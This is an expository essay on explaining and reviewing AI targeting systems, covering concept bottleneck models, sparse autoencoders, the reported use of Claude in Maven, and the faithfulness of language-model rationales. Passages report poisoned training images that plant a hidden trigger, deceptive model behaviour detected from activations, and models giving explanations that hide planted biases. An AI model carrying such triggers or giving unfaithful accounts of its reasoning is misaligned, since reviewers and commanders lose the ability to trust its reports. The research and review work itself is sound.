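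The direction may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. If every picture of a gun barrel shows a tank on sand, the boundary could separate tanks from other things, or sand from other ground. Kim and colleagues suggest fitting the direction between two chosen sets of pictures instead, so the adviser could compare pictures of the same tanks with and without their barrels. She could also sort her own pictures by how well they match the direction. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", pinstripes came first. If empty beaches came first for "gun barrel", she would know that something was wrong.

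### Building the concepts into the model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) makes the concepts part of the model. The first stage of a *concept bottleneck model* scores each concept, and the second stage calculates the class from those scores alone. Someone must label the training pictures with both the concepts and the class.

A supplier could build the vehicle classifier this way, with a second stage that calculates

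total = 4 × barrel + 2 × turret + 1 × tracks − 3.

Suppose the first stage mistakes an excavator's arm for a gun barrel and gives scores of 0.9 for barrel, 0.2 for turret and 1 for tracks. The total is 2.0, which converts to a confidence of 0.88 in "armoured military vehicle". If an operator corrects the barrel score to 0, the total falls to −1.6 and the confidence to 0.17. Nobody can make this correction while a munition is diving, but a user of a decision-support system could, and a reviewer's advisers could change scores during trials to see how much each concept affects the confidence.

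Koh and colleagues tested such models on knee X-rays and bird photographs. On 36,369 X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, they graded arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the bottleneck models were less accurate than an ordinary network. But they did better when the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and switched the backgrounds for the test:

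| Share of birds misidentified | Original photographs | Switched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Both stages trained together ("joint") | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Second stage trained on the first stage's scores ("sequential") | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Second stage trained on the true concepts ("independent") | 24.0% | 48.2% |

Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to many species sharing each concept, so the model sees black wings against many backgrounds. The munition's classifier might benefit less because some of its concepts are shared less widely. Tanks and excavators both have tracks, but gun barrels appear almost only on armoured vehicles, so "gun barrel" would be as closely tied to sand in the training pictures as the label is. Even the better bird models misidentified nearly half the birds.

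### Scores that carry more than the concept

A bottleneck helps the reviewer only if the barrel score carries no information except about barrels. Researchers call any extra information *leakage*. Suppose the barrel score is 0.97 for tanks on sand and 0.91 for tanks on grass. Both scores indicate a barrel, but the second stage can learn to treat anything above 0.95 as a sign of sand.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of this in the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one concept and compared them with a model given the concept's true value. For one concept, the model given the true value had a typical error of 0.80. The joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts, so its one score must have carried far more information than the concept. The independent model's error was 0.79,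 so separate training seemed to prevent the problem.

A model's score for a concept can also carry information unrelated to that concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, then trained the first stage of a model to score "is a four" and "is a five". These concepts were useless for telling the remaining odd digits from the even ones, yet a second stage trained on the scores did so with 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The scores still varied with a digit's shape, and the second stage used that variation.

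One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, hold that such models can't leak, by definition, if the two stages are also trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Rounding can also reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models with yes-or-no concepts start out far less accurate than its own, which penalise extra information during training. Rounding also wouldn't correct a first stage that detects barrels by the sand under them.

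Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is not always a fault. In practice, lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list may be inaccurate. He considers some leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts. This is a good argument for engineers, since nobody can list every visible feature of an armoured vehicle. It is less reassuring for a reviewer, because the leaked information could be the colour of the sand rather than the shape of the hull. He accepts that worries about spurious features are legitimate, but regards such features as a problem with neural networks in general.

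An adviser can measure leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes predicting the label from the concepts that should be least informative about it, once with the model's scores for those concepts and once with their true values. If the model's scores predict the label better, they carry information beyond the concepts themselves. For the munition, the adviser can also replace the sand with grass and see whether the barrel score changes.

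The reviewer should also check how people labelled the concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues found that saliency maps for "leg colour" didn't highlight the bird's leg, and *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) concluded from similar maps that the models don't need to see a part to make a prediction about it. Saliency maps are weak evidence, as the tests of those methods showed, but the labels are a plausible cause. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels in training. If a supplier labels every picture of a T-72 "gun barrel", including those where trees hide the barrel, the model's first stage will learn to infer the barrel from the rest of the tank.

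### The choice of examples and concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene-recognition network using two collections of labelled pictures. The explanation for "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, but plaything and road with the second. They also fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The two vectors for the same concept had an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, although each vector separated its own examples well.

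They advise using examples that resemble the training data. For the munition, those are desert pictures, but the reviewer wants to know about forests. The adviser could fit "gun barrel" separately on desert and forest pictures and compare the results. If they differ, the desert result is weak evidence about forests.

The same study found that concepts are often harder to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a measure where higher is better, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. All five main concepts in the explanation for "bathroom", including toilet and shower, were harder to recognise than bathrooms. A network is unlikely to identify bathrooms by first detecting things that are harder to recognise. From a munition's height, a gun barrel may be only a few pixels wide, so a classifier could easily learn to recognise tanks by other features.

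Adding more concepts to an explanation doesn't necessarily help a human reader. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants looking for concepts in pictures spotted 72% of those present when they had a list of 8, but only 57% when they had a list of 32. Most participants preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

### Searching the whole model

TCAV tests the concepts an adviser names. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also looks for concepts nobody expected. For each unit in the network, it collects the pictures that activate the unit most and crops them to the relevant part. A second model, trained to match pictures with words, turns these crops into a list of numbers that SemanticLens can compare with phrases such as "palm tree". SemanticLens also estimates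 how much each unit contributes to a label. An auditor lists valid and spurious concepts for the label, and a person then inspects the units that match neither list.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a widely used photograph classifier. Some of the units important for "ox" matched curved horns, but others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people. To test whether these cues affected the classifier's labels, the researchers generated pictures that contained them but no ox. A single cue had little effect, but when a picture combined all three, "ox" was among the top five labels more than half the time. Spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel", also contributed to each of the 26 other classes they examined.

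They also audited a skin cancer classifier and found units that responded to red skin, plasters and rulers. Removing 40 of the 512 units in one layer hardly reduced its sensitivity to them, and adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless samples by more than 20%. Retraining it on pictures with such marks added at random worked much better. Deleting the "sand units" from the munition's classifier might therefore achieve little.

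The audit also depends on the second model, which can give units the wrong names. For the skin images, Dreyer and colleagues used one trained on skin lesions. A buyer of a radar-guided munition would need one that matches radar images with words for vehicle parts.

Radar images of targets are hard to label. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that only a well-trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between them. Some recent systems use information closer to human concepts than a bare label. *MTSGL* (2025) trains an aircraft recogniser on radar images with annotations of the aircraft's structure, and *SAR-RAG* (2026) retrieves images of known vehicles for comparison and estimates a target's dimensions. A reviewer can check an estimated length against the real vehicle, but a correct length doesn't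 prove that the system used length to choose its label. Shaya showed that a network can often identify a vehicle from the surrounding grass alone.

### From gun barrels to military objectives

Suppose all these problems are solved, and the reviewer knows that the classifier identifies armoured vehicles by their guns, turrets and tracks. The law allows attacks on military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

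Concept evidence is most useful for an object's *nature*. A tank is military by nature, and its nature is largely visible, so a classifier that relies on the barrel, turret and tracks is using features that bear on the legal question. Concept evidence can also concern visible signs of protection. The adviser could test "red cross on the roof" with TCAV and would hope for a score near 0, which would mean that the emblem lowers the total for "armoured military vehicle" in nearly every picture. This test covers only part of the rule, because the law protects medical vehicles for what they do, and the emblem only makes them recognisable.

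*Use* and *purpose* are much harder to see. A lorry carrying shells can look exactly like one carrying grain, and purpose concerns what someone intends to do with an object later. A map may show an object's *location*, but whether a bridge matters to an enemy's advance depends on the enemy's plans. Military advantage also depends on circumstances. A tank in a museum has the same barrel, turret and tracks as one at the front, so it could get the same concept scores, although destroying it would normally offer no advantage.

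The rules about people depend even more on conduct. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A program could learn to recognise "person digging beside a road", but the person may be burying a bomb or repairing a drain. Carrying a rifle isn't proof of participation either, since a farmer may carry one to guard his animals.

A person is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, if an enemy has captured them, they clearly express an intention to surrender, or wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. This holds only if they refrain from hostile acts and don't try to escape. Raised hands and white flags are visible, so a system could learn them as signs of surrender. But a wounded soldier lying still can look like one taking cover, and a single image can't show whether someone is about to resume fighting.

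A supplier could still label thousands of pictures "military objective" and add that concept to a bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment from the concepts that doctors read from a tissue sample, but those concepts don't show whether the cancer has spread, which also affects the right treatment. The model's score for another concept, such as the tumour's grade, may then include clues about the spread, and a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for no medical reason. "Military objective" also depends on facts that the pictures don't contain, so whoever labels them must either know those facts already or guess from appearance. The classifier would learn what such objects tended to look like in one campaign, and high accuracy for the concept would mean only that it agreed with the labellers.

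A bottleneck can nevertheless give the reviewer firm evidence of what a weapon leaves out. If its scores don't leak extra information, the second stage can't respond to anything that isn't on the list of concepts. For example, if a munition's list contains only barrel, turret and tracks, a crew waving a white flag will not cause it to call off an attack. The reviewer can then require that a person watch for signs of surrender and be able to stop the attack, or restrict the munition to situations where commanders can rule out surrender.

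## Can researchers read a model's reasons from its internal workings?

Most concept-based methods check for concepts that someone has already named. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to identify the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour, including ones nobody expected. For the munition, this would mean finding the parts of the classifier that respond to sand, tracing their connections to the label, and switching them off to see whether the label changes.

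### A car detector built from windows and wheels

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that recognises objects in photographs. They use *feature* to mean a unit, or a combination of units in one layer, whose value tracks something in the picture, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A *circuit* is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

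One unit in a fairly late layer responds to cars. Olah and colleagues traced it to detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the layers before it. Each connection is a small grid of weights, so the weights show where a part has to appear. The car unit responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

Anyone who understands this circuit can predict how the unit will behave. It should respond less to a picture with the wheels above the windows, and it should stop responding to wheels if an engineer sets the weights from the wheel detector to zero. Olah and colleagues stress that such edits can disprove an account of a circuit. A tank detector in the vehicle classifier might similarly respond to a turret above tracks. The reviewer would then want to know whether it responds to an excavator's cab as it does to a turret, which the adviser could test with photographs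 of excavators.

The group's most thorough study is of units that detect curved edges. They generated images and collected photographs that activate these units, drew artificial curves, and rotated photographs to see when each unit stopped responding. They also read the weights leading into and out of the units, then wrote replacement weights by hand that largely reproduced the behaviour of the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the reverse-engineered algorithm in detail. No saliency map has support of this kind. But a curve is much simpler than a tank, and the group spent thousands of hours on individual units. Olah and colleagues also accept that an account of a circuit covers much less than the whole model's behaviour.

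### Pictures of what a unit responds to

The generated images come from *feature visualisation*, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise a unit's value. Because the program makes every change for that purpose, the finished image shows something that activates the unit, but it may not show everything that does. It may also look unlike anything a camera could record. The image for InceptionV1's dog-head detector, for example, has an impossible geometry. Olah and colleagues therefore also check which real photographs activate a unit.

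Even with both kinds of evidence, it can be hard to say what a unit detects. Olah and colleagues note that people often lack clear language for distinguishing a unit that detects an object from one that detects a texture associated with it. An image that looks like a turret could come from a unit that responds to camouflage paint. A reviewer therefore can't conclude from a feature visualisation that the classifier recognises turrets, but can use it to help choose which vehicles to photograph next.

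Researchers also disagree about how many units have a readable meaning. Olah and colleagues believe that units, or combinations of them, are typically understandable, but acknowledge that many other researchers are deeply sceptical. *ESSI* (2026), which studies how to search for concepts in a vision model, calls readable units "the exception, not the norm". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because *ESSI* is describing single units, while Olah and colleagues also count combinations.

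Single units are hard to read because many respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for a link between any of 25 pairs of meanings.

The car detector shows how such mixtures arise. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, and it no longer has a separate unit for cars. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and think it lets a network store more features than it has units. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

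Suppose a layer of the vehicle classifier has only two units. A gun barrel gives them the values (1, 0), tracks give (0, 1), and sand gives (0.6, 0.8). The layer represents three features with two units. An adviser who examined each unit separately would find one that responds to barrels and sand and another that responds to tracks and sand, but none that responds to sand alone.

### Separating the mixture

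A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that engineers train to separate mixed features. It converts the activations of one layer into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard penalty that training reduces:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

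Here x is the list of activations, h is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the list of rebuilt activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. The first term of L, the reconstruction error, adds up the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The second term adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, which the engineers choose. A larger λ pushes the autoencoder to use fewer or weaker features.

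A picture of empty desert gives the two units the values (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild these exactly from the sand feature at strength 1, or from the barrel feature at 0.6 and the tracks feature at 0.8. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.10 and 0.14, so training favours the single feature. The autoencoder learns this feature without a label, and a person names it afterwards by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

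The same arithmetic can mislead the adviser. A distant tank on grass, with a faint barrel at 0.6 and faint tracks at 0.8, produces the same activations as the empty desert, so the autoencoder would indicate sand. With hundreds of units, such exact matches should be rare.

A more serious problem arises when two things nearly always appear together, as tanks and sand do in the supplier's pictures. A picture of a barrel on sand, with both at strength 1, gives the values (1.6, 0.8). Separate barrel and sand features would have a total strength of 2, but a single "barrel on sand" feature would need only 1.79, so merging them lowers the sparsity term. The correlation that led the classifier to rely on sand can therefore also stop the autoencoder from isolating sand. The adviser can reduce this risk by training the autoencoder on the classifier's activations for a wider range of pictures, including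 tanks on grass and sand without tanks.

### Switching a feature off

Once the adviser has found a feature for sand, she can change it while the classifier is running. *Ablation* sets the feature to zero or to its average value, and the later layers then use the changed value. *Activation patching* copies activations from one picture's run into another's. An attribution map assigns credit to parts of the picture but doesn't identify a feature she can change. She can test those credits by editing the picture, but this changes everything in the network that responds to the edited region.

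In the earlier example, replacing the sand with grass cut the gap between the classifier's two totals from 2.6 to −0.4. Suppose the adviser keeps the original picture but sets the sand feature to zero, and the gap falls from 2.6 to 0.2. The sand feature then accounts for 2.4 of the 3.0 points lost when grass replaced the sand. The remaining 0.6 must come from something else, perhaps a second feature for shadows on pale ground.

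*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends three checks on a feature. The first is whether removing the feature removes the effect. The second is whether activating it alone produces the effect. To test this, the adviser could copy the sand feature into a picture of a lorry on asphalt. If the label changes to "armoured military vehicle", the munition may be dangerous to any lorry in a desert. The third is whether the feature affects only what its name suggests, so switching off "sand" should do almost nothing to a tank on grass. The adviser should also rebuild the activations without switching anything off, because an imperfect autoencoder can change the label on its own.

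If all this works, the reviewer can learn what about the ground affects the classifier, whereas the trial on grass showed only that the ground matters. If the pictures that activate the "sand" feature most include snow, concrete and salt flats, the classifier probably responds to pale, uniform surfaces. The reviewer then has reason to order trials in snow and on airfields, which nobody had connected with the problem with sand.

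The adviser may also be able to search for cues that nobody suspects. She can rank all the features by how much each one raises the total for "armoured military vehicle", then look at the pictures behind the highest-ranked ones. She doesn't need a list of concepts or a second model to supply names, but someone has to notice from the pictures that a feature has nothing to do with armour.

### An aircraft classifier

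No public study appears to have analysed a military targeting model in this way, though suppliers and defence laboratories may have done so privately. The nearest published example may be a student project, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), which trained a modern convolutional network to sort photographs into 70 families of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737, with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last set of features represents each photograph as a 7 by 7 grid, with 768 numbers for each cell. A sparse autoencoder expanded these into 8,192 features.

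Sharma inspected the hundred strongest features and chose eight that looked meaningful, including landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None corresponded exactly to a single concept. The landing-gear feature also responded to engines, and its fifty strongest examples all came from Boeing 737s, so "part of a 737" might be a better name.

He then tested each feature on its fifty strongest examples. In one experiment he blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was strongest, and in another he switched off the feature itself. As controls, he blurred random places and switched off random features.

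| Change | Share of labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Blur the feature's strongest cell | 1.5% |
| Blur a random cell | 0.5% |
| Blur the strongest cell and its neighbours | 22.0% |
| Blur a random cell and its neighbours | 4.5% |
| Switch off the feature in every cell | 0% |

Blurring the larger region lowered the total for the correct aircraft by 4.5 on average, while switching off the feature everywhere lowered it by only 0.1. Sharma infers that the features point to parts of the photograph that matter, but the network spreads its evidence over many features. The first inference is weaker than it appears, because a random region may contain only sky or tarmac. Blurring another part of the aircraft would have been a fairer comparison.

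The zero in the last row should make the munition's adviser cautious. If she switches off one "sand" feature and the label stays the same, the classifier may still depend on sand through a dozen similar features. She would have to switch off whole groups of features, as Sharma also proposes, and use the trial on grass to check that she had found enough of them. Dreyer's group had a similar experience when it removed units from its skin cancer classifier.

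The autoencoder in this study preserved nearly all the variation in the activations, scoring 0.998 out of 1. This score measures only how well the features rebuild the activations. Barez and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can rebuild them by a different process from the one the model uses. A supplier could therefore quote a high score as proof that the analysis had captured the model when it had not.

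### How much the analysis leaves out

The AI company Anthropic has gone furthest in tracing whole chains of features. Its *attribution graphs*, published in 2025, show how features in a language model activate one another as the model predicts the word that follows a prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features that can act on any later layer do much of the calculation. They can then work out how much each feature contributes to the others and to the answer.

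The replacement can match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only because the researchers copy parts of the original's calculation and add corrections for the remaining errors. Without these additions, its most likely next word matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts, and the original was a fairly small model. The two may reach the same word by different routes, so this result doesn't show that the features explain half the model's behaviour. The graphs also take as given the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it uses, so they don't explain how those words are selected.

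Computing time is another obstacle for large models. Barez and colleagues report that preparing the replacement for a language model with nine billion weights took about 3,844 hours on a high-end chip. A vehicle classifier is hundreds of times smaller, so its buyer would probably have enough computing power for the analysis.

A second run of the analysis may also find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing only the random starting weights. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made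 artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence. It reports that the features that reappear in new runs carry most of the information that matters for reconstructing activations and for the model's predictions. The other features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details. Even these reflect patterns that recur across runs, although each autoencoder divides those patterns into features differently.

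Sand is in nearly every desert picture, so it should produce a stable feature. Features for rare things may be less stable. A red cross on a vehicle's roof might appear in only a handful of training pictures, and the feature for it could be present in one training run and missing from the next. The adviser should therefore train several autoencoders and record which findings recur.

A feature can also fail to respond when it should. Barez and colleagues describe a language-model feature for words starting with S that stays inactive for "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. If the classifier's autoencoder had a separate feature for dunes, the "sand" feature might stay inactive in pictures of dunes, and an adviser who relied on it would wrongly conclude that sand played no part in those classifications.

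Finding nothing suspicious therefore proves little. Barez and colleagues want analysts to state how much they examined. They would accept a statement that no deception circuit was found among the components with the highest scores, but not a statement that none exists. In the munition's file, the adviser could write that she used three autoencoders and 2,000 desert pictures, and found no background feature among the 500 features that most affected the label. The reviewer would then know that the search had not covered forests.

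### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a complete and stable analysis might not give a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and calculated XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

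A network can calculate XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and combine the results. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the trained network, and both fitted perfectly, each in several places. They also found many circuits inside the network that each calculated XOR without error on their own, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit.

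Researchers tested algorithms proposed as explanations of a network, using interventions similar to activation patching. They changed a step in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network and compared the outputs. Incompatible explanations got perfect scores. Such a test can disprove an explanation, but passing it doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits. Statisticians would say that the explanation is not *identifiable*.

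Whether competing explanations are a problem for a reviewer depends on what she needs an explanation for. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the competing explanations agree on all of them, so anyone who only wants to predict the output can use the simplest. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic position, under which an explanation need only predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. The reviewer of the munition mainly wants predictions, but its classifier could receive far more than four different pictures. One circuit based on turrets and another based on pale ground might both reproduce the classifier's labels in the desert and then disagree in a forest. Testing them on forest pictures would show which one predicts better. An investigator who needs the true cause of a particular strike would have a harder problem, because two explanations that predict the same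 label could attribute it to different parts of the system.

Better analysis can also overturn an explanation that looked sound. Barez and colleagues describe three teams' attempts to explain how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. The second team argued that the first team's account was incomplete and proposed another, and the third showed that both were incomplete. None of these researchers had a contract that depended on the answer, and the networks they studied were far simpler than a vehicle classifier.

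### Simpler tools often do as well

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that *linear probes* were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in messages to a language model when the messages differed from the training examples. A probe works like the boundary used to find a concept activation vector, but is used to detect whether a concept is present. Partly because of this disappointing result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

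Like the reviewer's problem, the task tests whether a method still works outside the conditions in which it was developed. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, which a reviewer may not. The case for autoencoders is strongest when nobody suspects a particular feature, because an adviser who suspects that a model relies on sand can fit a probe with pictures of sand and grass instead.

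Evidence that sparse autoencoders help identify spurious correlations is mixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the autoencoders looked promising at first, but that simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, and they still call them an exciting technique. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also mentions a success by Marks and colleagues, who used circuits of autoencoder features to identify and remove bias from classifiers, but notes that such positive studies each examine a single example in detail and vary in how rigorously they compare the result with simpler methods.

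If a supplier offers an analysis of the munition's internal features, the buyer should ask what a simpler method found. Sorting the test errors by terrain, for example, might reveal the same weakness and would be much easier for the reviewer to follow.

### The field in 2026

The best argument for looking inside a model is that some faults don't appear in ordinary tests. Barez and colleagues describe deceptive behaviour in language models that standard evaluations missed but researchers could detect from the models' activations. Goussac and Liivoja warn of tampering with training images, which could give a targeting model a comparable fault. For example, the model might label a tank "other" whenever the tank has a certain symbol painted on it.

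An autoencoder might also miss this fault. It learns from the activations that its training images produce, so it is unlikely to learn a feature for the symbol if none of those images contains it. The adviser would do better to include the supplier's original training images, which must contain the symbol if the enemy planted the fault through them.

Researchers in the field acknowledge that much remains to be done. In 2025, Sharkey and more than two dozen others from universities, non-profit groups and companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, but that this assumption is largely untested. They note that the field has no widely accepted standards for judging its methods. They recommend using internal analysis alongside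 tests of behaviour, and don't regard it as sufficient by itself.

Recent progress also has limited relevance to the munition because most of it concerns language models. Circuit research began with convolutional networks like InceptionV1, but Barez and colleagues report that large-scale studies of features and circuits in modern convolutional networks remain scarce. Methods designed for attention in language models don't carry over directly to a network without attention.

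*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, continues this trend by introducing a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. According to a summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the tool measures how a model's activations affect later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts the model is ready to put into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe the team's finding as a "reportable" part of the model's activity, located in a band of intermediate layers. Such a tool might eventually help reviewers of decision-support systems that write summaries or recommend targets in words, but the vehicle classifier produces only two numbers.

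## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning be relied on?

A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Unlike the vehicle classifier, it can recommend a target and also explain why in a paragraph that a lawyer can read without an adviser to translate it. But the model produces this explanation in the same way as any other text, so the reasons it gives may be plausible without being faithful to how it reached the recommendation. This is already a practical concern, because US forces reportedly used a language model to help find targets in 2026.

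### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, planning the strikes with the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven gathers intelligence from many sources (179 at US Central Command in 2024) on a single map. Image-recognition models label possible targets, and a user can select one, compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen. A language model lets users ask questions in ordinary words and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for this. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

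Accounts of what Claude did differ. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven and Claude together produced hundreds of possible targets before the attack, with coordinates and a ranking by importance (News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). Sources also told CNN that tools like Claude flagged potential targets (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead helps to identify points of interest. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as a sophisticated interface that coordinates other models. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

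Some of the disagreement may be about words. If Claude summarised twenty reports and the summary named a site, one officer might call that a point of interest and another a suggested target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure may be the number of targets struck. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a senior Pentagon official claimed in June that US forces had also used xAI's language model Grok.

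TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators the same, and a Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. These statements don't cover what the person approving a strike saw on the screen.

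More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. No public account reproduces Claude's outputs, establishes whether they came with reasons or sources, or shows how often officers rejected them. The Pentagon may not always know these details either. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

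### Rationales, chains of thought and citations

Suppose a state is considering a decision-support system that reads intelligence reports and recommends targets. (Whether the law requires a review of such software depends partly on the state.) In a trial, the system recommends a warehouse as a target, identifying it as an ammunition store.

The system might add a *written rationale*, such as "lorries arrive at night and the site has armed guards". The model writes this after the recommendation, so the rationale can't have caused the recommendation. A commander can use the rationale as a list of claims to check. It proves to a reviewer only that the system can generate an argument for its recommendation, and a language model can usually generate one for the opposite recommendation too.

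A *chain of thought* is the working a model writes out before it answers. Each new word depends on the words already written, so the chain can influence the answer. If the chain faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer, a reviewer can see which facts the recommendation rested on, and an investigator can find the step that went wrong. Companies often show users only a summary, which may add errors, so a buyer should ask for the full chain.

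A *citation* points to an item of intelligence. For example, a model might cite a drone image taken on 3 February for its claim that lorries were present. An officer can open the image and check whether it shows lorries. If it does, the record supports the claim, but the citation does not show whether the image affected the model's recommendation.

### Experiments with planted hints

In the standard test of a model's stated reason, researchers add a detail to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions the detail. This resembles the trial in which the adviser replaced sand with grass.

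In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention biases planted in their prompts when explaining their answers. In one version, the prompt included several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Following such biases lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The others gave ordinary-looking arguments for a wrong answer.

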